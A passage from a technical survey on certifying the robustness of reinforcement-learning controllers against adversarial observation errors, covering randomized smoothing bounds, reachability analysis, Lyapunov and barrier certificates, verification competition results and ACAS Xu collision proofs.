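Later attacks lowered returns again. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several, including attacks that link the perturbations of successive steps. It also cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz in which policies trained for robustness remained vulnerable to perturbations that don't depend on the policy.

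Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the largest evaluation so far, in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. For each of eight training methods in each of three MuJoCo environments, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings and tested each attacker over 1,000 runs. Earlier work had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Evaluating one method in one environment took about 1,382 processor-hours. On HalfCheetah, the most robust policy had a return of 4,983 without an attack and 4,802 under the worst attacker. On Hopper, the eight methods had returns between 2,276 and 3,555 without an attack, and all fell below 1,500 under attack. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' robustness, because Andam and colleagues report the candidate policy for each method that held up best under attack.

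The HalfCheetah result is good evidence that the policy is hard to attack with current techniques, but no number of failed attacks gives a lower bound on the return under attack, because an untried method may succeed. For example, stopping a standard Ant policy seemed to be the worst an attack could do until the trained adversary made it run backwards.

### Estimating the worst case without a model

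Training thousands of attackers is expensive, and Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid it by estimating the worst-case return directly. Their method, WocaR-RL, uses bound propagation to find a set $\hat{A}(s)$ that contains every action the adversary could trigger in state $s$. It then trains a network $Q(s,a)$, called a critic, to satisfy

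$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'\in \hat{A}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation has exactly one solution. Liang and colleagues prove that it equals the worst-case return after action $a$ if $\hat{A}$ contains only the actions that the adversary can trigger. If bound propagation also includes actions the adversary can't trigger, the solution is lower than the true worst case, so it is still a safe estimate. During training, the policy learns to prefer actions with both a high worst-case value and a high ordinary value. On Walker, another simulated body, Liang and colleagues report 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training samples.

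Andam and colleagues got a very different result with the worst-case term alone. On HalfCheetah, the policy earned 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the worst attacker. With a penalty on action changes added, it earned 4,786 without an attack and 4,397 under the worst attacker. The second version is probably closer to the original method, which also penalizes action changes, with more weight on the states where the choice of action matters most. But training the first policy to raise its estimated worst-case return still left its actual return under attack below zero.

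The proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, but the critic only approximates that solution. If the two sides of the equation differ by up to $e$ for the critic, its values can be wrong by up to $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100e$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Continuous actions add another error, because Liang and colleagues search for the minimum over $a'$ with 50 steps of gradient descent. A search that stops short of the minimum returns a value that is too high, so this error is always on the unsafe side. They found that 50 steps were enough in their experiments, but they don't prove it.

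The critic also learns about $p$ only from recorded transitions, and WocaR-RL saves effort by recording none under attack. Transitions that only an attack would cause appear in the data only if random variation in the policy's actions during training happens to produce them. In the lane example, an unattacked car never holds its course at the edge, so its records contain no information about $q$. A critic fitted to those records therefore has no basis for determining whether the worst-case return from the middle is 5 or 2.14. The equation gives a certificate only if someone supplies limits on $p$ that hold for every action the adversary could cause, including actions the policy has never taken.

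## Which whole-trajectory certificates need no model, and what do they assume instead?

A certificate needs no limits on $p$ when the adversary can't change any action along a run. Other certificates avoid an explicit model by searching a simulator or by counting successes in runs with noisy observations.

### Runs in which no action changes

If every action along a run has a certificate, the attacked run matches the unattacked one, provided that both have the same starting state and the same random events in the environment. Both runs then take the same first action and reach the same second state, where the next certificate applies, and so on to the end.

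The conclusion covers only that start and those random events, but a weaker claim about new runs is still possible. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues tested a policy over 50 runs and certified every action against changes of 1/255 in pixel brightness. If fewer than 94% of all runs had complete certificates, the chance of getting 50 complete ones in a row would be less than one in twenty. So if future runs have starts and random events drawn from the same distribution as the tests, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of them will have complete certificates. An adversary limited to such changes can't alter those runs.

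Few policies qualify. A standard Pong policy in the same experiments had no certified actions, and an attack lowered its score from 21, the maximum, to −21. Zhang and colleagues trained another policy with a penalty estimated by simulated attacks. It kept its score of 21 under attack but had no certified actions either. With continuous actions, the argument fails at the first step because even a tiny change in steering leads to a slightly different second state.

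If 30 steps lack certificates, checking them may require the billion runs mentioned earlier, although many of those steps may not matter. Wu and colleagues plotted the largest certified perturbation over time in Pong and found that it rises as the ball approaches the policy's paddle and falls when the ball has left the screen or has just started moving towards the opponent. The certificates are weakest when the choice of action matters least, but proving that a changed action is harmless requires knowing what happens after it.

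### Searching every run that an attack could cause

Wu and colleagues reduce the number of runs by working out which actions a perturbation of a given size could cause. Their method, CROP-LoRE, certifies a policy that averages the network's scores over many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ be that average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and number the actions from the highest score to the lowest. The radius for the top $k$ actions is

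$$r^k = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde{Q}(s,a_1)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde{Q}(s,a_{k+1})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the perturbation is smaller than $r^k$, the agent still takes one of the top $k$ actions. The formula works because averaging over noise makes the score change slowly: a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ moves $\Phi^{-1}(\tilde{Q})$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ for each action. The value for the top action can fall by that much while the value for a lower-ranked action rises by that much, so the lower-ranked action can overtake only if the gap between them is at most $2\|\delta\|/\sigma$.

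Suppose three actions have average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Then $r^1$ is about 0.016 and $r^2$ about 0.055. A perturbation of 0.01 can't change the action, one of 0.03 might change it to the second action, and one of 0.06 might change it to either of the other two.

The search starts with no perturbation and a single run. It then raises the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ to the smallest radius at which some state along the run gains another possible action, takes that action, and follows the new run to its end, branching wherever $\varepsilon$ allows more than one action. The lowest return among all the branches is a lower bound on the return at that $\varepsilon$. The next value of $\varepsilon$ comes from a queue of radii not yet reached. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its reward so far equals the lowest return already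 found. Wu and colleagues changed the scoring of one game so that losing a ball carried no penalty, which made this shortcut possible.

Wu and colleagues ran the search over 200 steps of Freeway and Pong. They measured the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ as a Euclidean length over a whole image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. In Freeway, where the player earns a point for each road crossing, the best policy had a guaranteed score of 2 at $\varepsilon=1.2$ with $\sigma=0.75$, and 1 with $\sigma=1$. Over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed score equalled the score under an actual attack, so in those cases the bound could not have been higher. In Pong, the method gave a non-zero bound only with little noise and for a narrow range of small perturbations. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and in a motorway driving task, policies earn rewards at almost every step. The search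 can therefore abandon fewer branches early, and they shortened those runs to 10 steps.

Searches took from a few hours to five days. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially, so Wu and colleagues advise against the method for long runs or large sets of actions. The policy is also slow to use, taking 2 to 9 seconds per decision on their machines to average over 10,000 noisy copies.

Each average is estimated from random samples and may be wrong with probability $\alpha = 0.05$. The paper gives the confidence in the whole search as $(1-\alpha)^N$, where $N$ is the number of explored states that the adversary can attack. It argues that $N$ is small because real attackers can strike only a few times, but its own definition of the adversary allows a strike at every step. For a single run of 200 steps, the formula then gives a confidence of 0.00004. A smaller $\alpha$ would fix this, and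 the margin for sampling error grows slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 divided by a million would keep the overall confidence at about 95% for a million states and make the margin about 2.4 times as wide.

A more serious limitation is that the environment must be deterministic, and the search must be able to return to an earlier state and try a different action. Atari games meet both conditions, since a fixed seed removes their randomness and a program can save and restore their state. Wu and colleagues point out that their method needs no explicit transition function, only an environment that it can step through and rewind. Real driving can't be rewound, so in practice the search runs in a simulator, which is itself a dynamics model. The bound also holds for only one starting state.

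### Adding noise and counting successes

A road can't be rewound, but a car can drive it many times. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return from such runs alone. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before choosing an action. They play whole episodes without an adversary and count how often some event happens, such as finishing without a crash. If the event has probability at least $p$ without an adversary, then with one it has probability at least

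$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big), \qquad B=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}.$$

$B$ is the adversary's budget for the entire run, and $\epsilon_t$ is the shift the adversary adds to the observation at step $t$. The actions may change under attack, and no individual step needs a certificate.

With $p=0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.645, so if $B$ equals $\sigma$, the guaranteed probability is $\Phi(0.645)$, or 0.74. If an adversary can shift every observation by 0.05, its budget grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens quickly on longer runs. In the figures that follow, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $p$ is still 0.95.

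| Steps | Total budget $B$ | $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.0004 |

Raising the noise to $\sigma=0.5$ would bring the guarantee over 100 steps back to 0.74, but only if the policy still succeeded 95% of the time with observations that noisy.

The budget is a Euclidean length, so small changes to every pixel use up much of it. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, and changing each by 1/255 gives a length of about 0.33. Over 100 images, the total length is about 3.3, more than 16 times a $\sigma$ of 0.2. So the adversary against which Zhang and colleagues certified every Pong action is far too strong for this formula at that noise level. The formula suits an adversary that makes larger changes at a few well-chosen moments.

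Kumar and colleagues bound the average return by applying the formula to the event "the return exceeds $x$" for every threshold $x$. The formula limits how far each probability can fall, and adding up the resulting lower bounds over all thresholds gives a lower bound on the average. These per-threshold bounds also give bounds on a percentile of the return, or on the risk-sensitive average that Li and colleagues certify for policies with the same kind of noise.

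### Why an adversary that adapts needs a new proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the same formula for image classifiers in 2019. The classifier sees one noisy image, which without an attack is drawn from a Gaussian centered on the original. An attack shifts the Gaussian without changing its shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows how much the probability of any event can drop when the Gaussian shifts by a given distance.

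During a run, the adversary sees how the policy responds to each noisy observation. If the noise on the first observation makes the car steer left, the adversary can infer something about that noise and choose its second shift accordingly. The second shift can therefore vary between runs, so the observations together no longer follow a single shifted Gaussian distribution. Treating the whole run as one large image would ignore this problem.

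Kumar and colleagues first show that a randomizing adversary has no advantage. Among all the ways its coin flips could turn out, at least one sequence does no worse for it than the average, so it might as well fix that sequence in advance. They then compare the probability density of a complete run $z$ with and without the attack. Let $\eta_i$ be the total error in the observation at step $i$, which is the noise plus any shift. The ratio is

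$$\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}(z)}{\mu_{\text{no attack}}(z)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\mathcal{N}(\eta_i;\,\epsilon_i,\sigma^2 I)}{\mathcal{N}(\eta_i;\,0,\sigma^2 I)}.$$

Each factor compares a Gaussian centred on the shift with one centred on zero. The transition probabilities cancel because, given the observations the policy received, the next state has the same probability whether the errors in those observations came from noise or from an adversary. The method therefore needs no model.

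The last part of the proof handles adaptive shifts by working backwards from the end of the run. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of a shift matters. The worst pair of shifts with lengths $a$ and $b$ at successive steps does no more harm than the worst single shift of length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ at the earlier step. Merging the shifts repeatedly leaves an adversary that uses its entire budget on the first observation, and the lemma applies directly to that adversary.

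The bound is the best possible given only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the policy wins if the first component of its noisy observation is below a threshold. An adversary that adds $B$ to that component lowers the chance of winning by exactly the amount in the formula.

This proof also extends an earlier bound on percentiles of the return to adaptive adversaries. Wu and colleagues derived that bound by fixing the noise for the whole run in advance, and they warned that it doesn't cover an adversary that adapts. The theorem applies to their bound because their policy adds noise in the same way and the bound is the same formula with $B=\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

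The certificate holds only if the adversary chooses each shift before it sees the noise for that step, so the noise must be added after the adversary acts. In the experiments, where policies look at several recent frames, the adversary may alter each frame only when it first appears, not later in the policy's memory. The certificate also applies only to the policy with noise, which may perform worse than the original when there is no attack.

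### What the samples certified

Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes for each certificate and report bounds with 95% confidence. They used four tasks: CartPole, Freeway, one round of Pong (about 100 steps), and Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb a hill within 999 steps. Mountain Car has continuous actions, so it can't be certified by showing that actions stay unchanged. In Pong and CartPole, the noisy policy's guaranteed average reward was higher than the average an ordinary policy earned under attack. The attack saved its budget for steps where the wrong action would do the most harm.

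Under attack, the noisy policies' returns stayed well above the guaranteed level. It was unclear whether the bound was pessimistic or the attack was weak. Such policies are hard to attack because the adversary can target the average effect of the noise, but the policy acts on one random draw.

The method's bound was too low to be useful on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The bound allows for the worst environment consistent with the samples, in which one early shift can ruin every later reward, but in Pong each round depends only loosely on the one before.

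A rough calculation shows how much ignoring this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the policy wins each round with probability 0.95, and the adversary can use a budget of $\sigma$ on each of 20 rounds. Its total budget in the $\ell_2$ norm is then about $4.5\sigma$. If an event over the whole game has probability 0.95 without an attack, the formula guarantees it a probability of only 0.002 under attack. If the rounds were completely independent, one could certify them one at a time, and the policy would keep at least a 74% chance of winning each. But whether the rounds are independent depends on the dynamics, and one can't determine it from the episode scores alone.

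### Better bounds and better policies

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with a single optimization. It finds the lowest average return among all distributions of runs within a certain distance of the sampled one. It measures that distance with an $f$-divergence, one of a family of formulas for how much two distributions differ, and this reduces the search to a convex problem with two unknowns. The method uses 1,000 noisy episodes to choose those two numbers and another 10,000 to calculate the bound, with 99% confidence.

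On CartPole and Freeway, Mu and colleagues report higher guaranteed returns than the threshold method gives, especially in Freeway and at larger budgets, though the advantage shrinks as the noise increases. The reported gain must come from how the two methods handle finite samples and a limited number of thresholds, unless one of the calculated bounds is too high. With Gaussian noise and a Euclidean budget, no valid bound that uses only the returns can beat the threshold method when it has unlimited samples and uses every threshold. An extension of the one-step game shows this. In it, the reward falls steadily as the first component of the noisy observation rises, at whatever rate reproduces the sampled distribution of returns. An adversary that adds $B$ to that component then lowers the probability of exceeding each threshold to the threshold method's bound, for all thresholds at once.

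Mu and colleagues also certify a budget on the sum of absolute changes, but the theorem by Kumar and colleagues already covers this because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length. Mu and colleagues' bound for attacks on actions extends the theorem more substantially. Its budget is the number of actions the adversary may replace. The policy deliberately picks a different action with some probability at each step, so a run with a few replaced actions could also have happened without an adversary. They demonstrate the bound on CartPole, which has two actions.

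Since the formula can't be improved, the remaining option is to train a policy that succeeds more often under more noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) does this by adding the certified radius to the training objective alongside the return. The radius over a whole run has no simple formula to train on, so the method replaces it with a per-step quantity based on the gap between the two highest Q-values. This raised certified returns at fixed radii, both in tasks with simple observations and in tasks with images. The method works only with discrete actions, and it takes the two Q-values from a reference network that may not represent the best policy accurately.

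### The samples have to come from the same environment

The transition probabilities cancel in the proof because they are the same with and without the adversary. If the tests take place in one environment and the policy then operates in another, the probabilities differ and no longer cancel.

In the lane example, suppose the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its readings and a run lasts 20 steps. Where $g$ is 1.4, the noise produces a typical offset of about 0.11 by the end of the run, well below the limit of 1, so the car would stay safe in all of 10,000 test runs. With 95% confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.9997, and the formula guarantees safety in 99% of runs against an adversary with a total budget of 0.1.

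Where $g$ is 1.7, the same noise grows at every step and produces a typical offset of about 2.9 after 20 steps. The car is safe in at most 27% of runs, even without an adversary. The policy, noise and formula are unchanged, and the 99% figure is correct for the environment where the tests took place.

A certificate can also mislead when the game is deterministic. A policy can beat such a game with memorized moves, so it could have a perfect certificate and still fail as soon as the game unfolded differently. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a version of the Atari games that adds randomness to the player's choice of actions.

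Sampling can therefore replace a dynamics model only when the test and deployment environments have the same dynamics and the same distribution of starting states. Researchers usually run their 10,000 episodes in a simulator, so the certificate holds for the simulator, which may differ from the physical system. If the tests in the lane example had been run where $g$ is 1.7, the measured $p$ would have been at most 0.27, and the formula would have guaranteed safety in at most about 5% of runs.

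## What can be proved when the dynamics are written down as equations?

In the lane example with $g=1.4$, the equation $s'=1.4s+a$ gives the next offset for every offset and steering action, including actions that no test has tried, so an engineer who knows it doesn't need 10,000 test runs. Engineers have two main ways to prove properties of whole runs from such equations. Reachability analysis computes how a set of states evolves over time, while certificate methods look for a function of the state whose behaviour over any single step is enough to prove what happens over all later steps.

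### Moving a set of states forward

Reachability analysis encloses the reachable set at each time step and checks that the enclosure avoids the unsafe region. It starts with the set of initial states and widens it by the largest observation error to cover every possible reading. Bound propagation through the network then gives a range containing every action the policy could take on those readings. Applying the equations to the initial states and these actions gives a set containing every possible next state, and the analysis repeats from that set.

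Suppose the car's offset is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. The readings then lie in $[0.1,0.5]$. The policy multiplies the reading by $-0.5$, so the actions lie in $[-0.25,-0.05]$. Multiplying the offset by 1.4 gives $[0.28,0.56]$, and adding the action gives $[0.03,0.51]$.

The true range is only $[0.13,0.41]$. The upper end of the computed interval, 0.51, pairs a car at offset 0.4 with the steering action for a reading of 0.1, but a car at 0.4 never gets a reading below 0.3. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible pair because it treats the offset and the action as unrelated.

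The next step starts from the wider interval, so the excess compounds. If the interval runs from $-w$ to $w$, one step of interval arithmetic gives a half-width of $1.9w+0.05$, because it adds the 1.4 from the offset to the 0.5 from the steering. In the real closed loop the steering opposes the offset, so the half-width is $0.9w+0.05$. For a car that starts at exactly 0, the computed interval passes the limit of 1 at step 5 and extends to about 21,000 by step 20, while the car never gets as far as 0.5. The interval is still a correct over-approximation, but it is too wide to prove that the car is safe.

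This also happens in practice. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, ran the interval-based tool immrax on the equations of a quadrotor drone. Up to 95% of its results were infinite because the numbers had overflowed.

### Keeping track of correlations

One remedy is to keep the action as a function of the state for as long as possible. In the lane example, the action always lies between $-0.5s-0.05$ and $-0.5s+0.05$. Substituting these bounds into the equation puts the next offset between $0.9s-0.05$ and $0.9s+0.05$, which gives the exact range. The linear bounds described earlier for neural networks work the same way, but they are loose wherever the network is nonlinear.

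With several state variables, the shape of the set matters too. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees. A square of states turns into a diamond of the same area, but the smallest upright box around that diamond has twice the area. If the computation replaces the set with such a box after every step, then after ten steps the computed set has 1,024 times the area of the true set, which hasn't grown. This is called the wrapping effect.

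Zonotopes avoid it for linear equations. A zonotope is the set of points

$$c+\beta_1g_1+\beta_2g_2+\dots,\qquad \text{each } \beta_i \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre and each $g_i$ is a direction. A rotation turns $c$ and every $g_i$, so the rotated square stays a rotated square. The shared $\beta_i$ also preserve correlations. In the lane example, write the offset as $0.3+0.1\beta_1$ and the sensor error as $0.1\beta_2$. The action is then $-0.15-0.05\beta_1-0.05\beta_2$, and the next offset is $0.27+0.09\beta_1-0.05\beta_2$, which again ranges from 0.13 to 0.41. The terms in $\beta_1$ partly cancel, as they should. When the network or the equations aren't linear, the tool approximates them and adds a new term to cover the approximation error.

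Many machines move continuously between control updates, so their equations give rates of change, and a tool has to enclose the solution over each short time step. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that covers the error. For $\dot{x}=-x$ over a tenth of a second, with a start $x_0$ between $-1$ and 1, repeated integration gives the polynomial $x_0(1-\tau+\tau^2/2)$, where $\tau$ is the elapsed time. To bound the error, the tool starts with a trial interval, say $\pm0.001$, adds it to the polynomial, substitutes the sum into the equation and integrates once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.00027. Because this is within the trial interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution also stays within 0.001 of the polynomial.

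Several tools use Taylor models for the equations and linear bounds for the network, but convert the set to plain intervals between the two steps, which loses the correlations. Shen and Chou preserve the correlations by requiring the upper and lower bounds on the network to have the same slope. The bounds then have the same form as a linear Taylor model, so the set can pass from the equations to the network and back without being converted to intervals.

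If the enclosure is still too wide, the tool can split the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, since halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

### Proving one step for all time

A Lyapunov function removes the need for a fixed horizon by assigning each state a number, a kind of energy, that falls at every step. Let $x^*$ be the target state, $D$ a box around it, and $S$ the states in $D$ where $V(x)<\rho$, for some threshold $\rho$. The conditions are

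$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for every other } x\in S,$$

$$V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)\ \text{ and }\ x_{t+1}\in D \quad\text{ for every } x_t\in S,$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The proof that this covers all time is short. If $x_t$ is in $S$, the next state is in $D$ and its $V$ is still below $\rho$, so the next state is in $S$ as well, and the same argument applies again. Since $V$ shrinks by at least the factor $1-\kappa$ each time, it tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

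A barrier function proves only that the system stays out of trouble. It is a function $h$ that is at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must satisfy

$$h(x)\ge0 \;\Rightarrow\; h\big(f(x,\pi(\hat{x}))\big)\ge0 \quad\text{ for every } \hat{x}\in B(x),$$

where $f$ gives the next state. Observation error enters through $\hat{x}$, because the condition has to hold for every reading the adversary may choose. In the lane example, $h(s)=1-|s|$ works when $g=1.4$: an offset of at most 1 becomes at most $0.9+0.05=0.95$. One line of arithmetic thus proves the car safe forever. When $g=1.7$, the same calculation gives 1.25 and the proof fails.

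A certificate may not exist if the error is too large. At $g=1.4$ the barrier tolerates errors of up to 0.2. Beyond that, no barrier function can work because the adversary can push the car past the limit. Lyapunov functions are more sensitive to error. An error of 0.1 can move a car that is exactly in the middle of the lane, so no Lyapunov function can decrease at every step there, and one can prove only that the car ends up close to the middle.

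Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, handle policies that don't see the true state by adding an observer, a network that estimates the state from sensor outputs. They treat the estimation error as extra state variables and prove that both the error and the distance to the target shrink to zero. They assume the only uncertainty is in the initial conditions, so their guarantee covers a poor first estimate but not an adversary who corrupts the sensor at every step.

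Finding $V$ is the hard part. Yang and colleagues train it together with the policy, then check the conditions over the whole box $D$, splitting the box where the bounds are too loose. Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease everywhere in $D$ but certified only a region $V<\rho$ that fitted inside the box. In an example with $V(x)=x^Tx$ on a square, that region is a circle covering 79% of the square, while Yang and colleagues' conditions certify all of it.

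*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses the verification bounds during training. Earlier methods trained on individual states that violated the conditions, which removed the violations but often left a network that was slow to verify. The new method instead reduces the largest possible violation over whole boxes of states, and splits the boxes that fail. The largest test system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. When the policy receives the true state, verification took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the certified region was 16 times as large as the best earlier one. With an observer, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times as large.

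Certificates can also turn the closed-loop problem back into a per-step one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a control envelope, which describes the safe actions in each state, and a logical proof from the equations that staying inside the envelope is safe forever. The method then checks that the network always picks an action inside the envelope. This check involves only the network, because the envelope already accounts for the dynamics. On a vertical collision-avoidance problem for aircraft, the method proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and mapped out the counterexamples in others.

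### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes which starting states an adversary can drive to failure. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the failure region, negative inside it, and let $M(x,t)$ be the smallest distance that the adversary can force between time $t$ and the horizon $T$. At the horizon, $M(x,T)=l(x)$. Earlier values follow from later ones:

$$M(x,t)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \min_{d,\,e}\,M(x',t+\Delta)\Big\},$$

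where $x'$ is the state a short time $\Delta$ later, $d$ is a physical disturbance and $e$ is an observation error. The method solves the continuous-time version of this equation on a grid of states. A start is safe if its $M$ is positive. This closely resembles the adversary's Bellman operator, with the distance to failure in place of the return.

Lin and colleagues added the error $e$ to this older method, which normally assumes that the controller sees the true state. Their taxiing aircraft has three state variables, and each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a grid of about a million points. The aircraft stays on the runway as long as the camera errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors measured on test images from a flight simulator. The proof doesn't cover a run that contains even one larger error. At 99.7% coverage the original controller could fail, but the same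 calculation found other controller settings that were still safe.

For a neural network, Lin and colleagues first bound the actions it can take at each grid point over all allowed readings, then let the adversary choose any action within those bounds. Their example is a rover driving in the dark at 1 metre per second, with a position error that grows by 0.1 metres every second. Bounding the network at 100 million grid points took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation over a 5-second horizon took another 20 seconds. For a simpler controller on the same rover, they also tried 10,000 random runs from every grid point, which missed many of the unsafe starting points.

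The tool NNV moves sets through the equations and replaces them with boxes at every step. On a smaller rover problem, the region that NNV couldn't prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. But grids are practical only for a few state variables. With 100 points per variable, the 12 variables of a quadrotor would need $10^{24}$ grid points. A numerical solution on a grid also has discretization errors.

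### What the tools can prove in 2026

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition for tools that try to prove, from written equations, that closed-loop systems meet their requirements. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Hidden layers × neurons | Result |
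|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 5 × 20 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Drive a unicycle to a target | 4 | 10 s | 1 × 500 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Steer round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 2 × 64 | CORA: 412 s; CROWN-Reach: 135 s |
| Steer round an obstacle, training on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | 2 × 64 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
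| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 3 × 64 | CORA: 33 s; CROWN-Reach: 58 min; JuliaReach: inconclusive |
| Limit a docking spacecraft's speed | 4 | 40 s | 2 × 256 | No tool proved it |

The two versions of the obstacle benchmark use the same equations and differ only in how the network was trained, so training for verifiability can matter as much as the choice of tool. The tools also find real failures. For example, three of them showed within seconds that a controller for an aeroplane with 12 state variables can break its requirement.

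The docking benchmark has simple equations, and simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its requirement, a speed limit that rises nonlinearly with distance. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of initial speeds. Frequent control updates also make proofs harder, because each decision adds some over-approximation. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the 10-second horizon. Only CORA completed that proof, and it had to shrink every range in the starting set to 40% of its original width.

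The list of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach got several times faster on some. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the equations in these benchmarks as either linear or fairly simple.

Results from Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, suggest that the number of state variables matters less than it used to. Running on a graphics processor, DiffReach enclosed 100 steps of a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 0.14 seconds, and 100 steps of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in 0.20 seconds. The position sets for the six quadrotors were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling 100,000 runs, and sampling can only underestimate the true set. These times aren't directly comparable with the competition's, because the initial uncertainty was $\pm0.05$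 and the competition's quadrotor has $\pm0.4$.

Long horizons remain a problem. When Shen and Chou followed neural controllers for up to five times as long as in their standard test, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting sets into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

### Aircraft that collide on paper

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The original design looks up its recommendations in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which are too large for older aircraft computers, so researchers compressed the tables into 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes.

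These networks are a standard test for verifiers, which mostly check them in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with 186 problems and a time limit of about two minutes per problem. A typical property to verify is that the network recommends a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Like per-step certificates, such properties don't rule out a collision, because they leave out the dynamics.

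Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the full control loop for two aircraft at the same height, with fixed speeds and an intruder flying straight. They obtained only a partial proof of safety over a 20-second horizon. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gave full proofs, but for simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

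Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the whole operating range by working backwards from every possible near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They could then run the networks on each relevant grid point instead of bounding their outputs, so the size of the networks hardly mattered. Their equations favor the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each recommendation instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

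Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Bak and Tran then restricted the equipped aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system is safe in that range. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The system wasn't safe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision at 964 when using the original networks. Random simulation is poor at finding such collisions. In 150 million simulated runs of encounters in which the aircraft's heights were converging, no collision occurred when the equipped aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

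The proof for fast aircraft also has limits. It applies to the system with rounding, checks for collisions once per second, and does not cover intruders that turn.

Another approach corrects a network's errors so that the combined system is guaranteed to match the original tables at every grid point. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run a network over every entry in the tables of two simplified systems and store the entries it gets wrong in a small lookup table, which overrides the network. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the combined system is nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advisories. The tables' ability to prevent collisions still depends on the dynamics model in the decision process that produced them.

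### What the equations leave open

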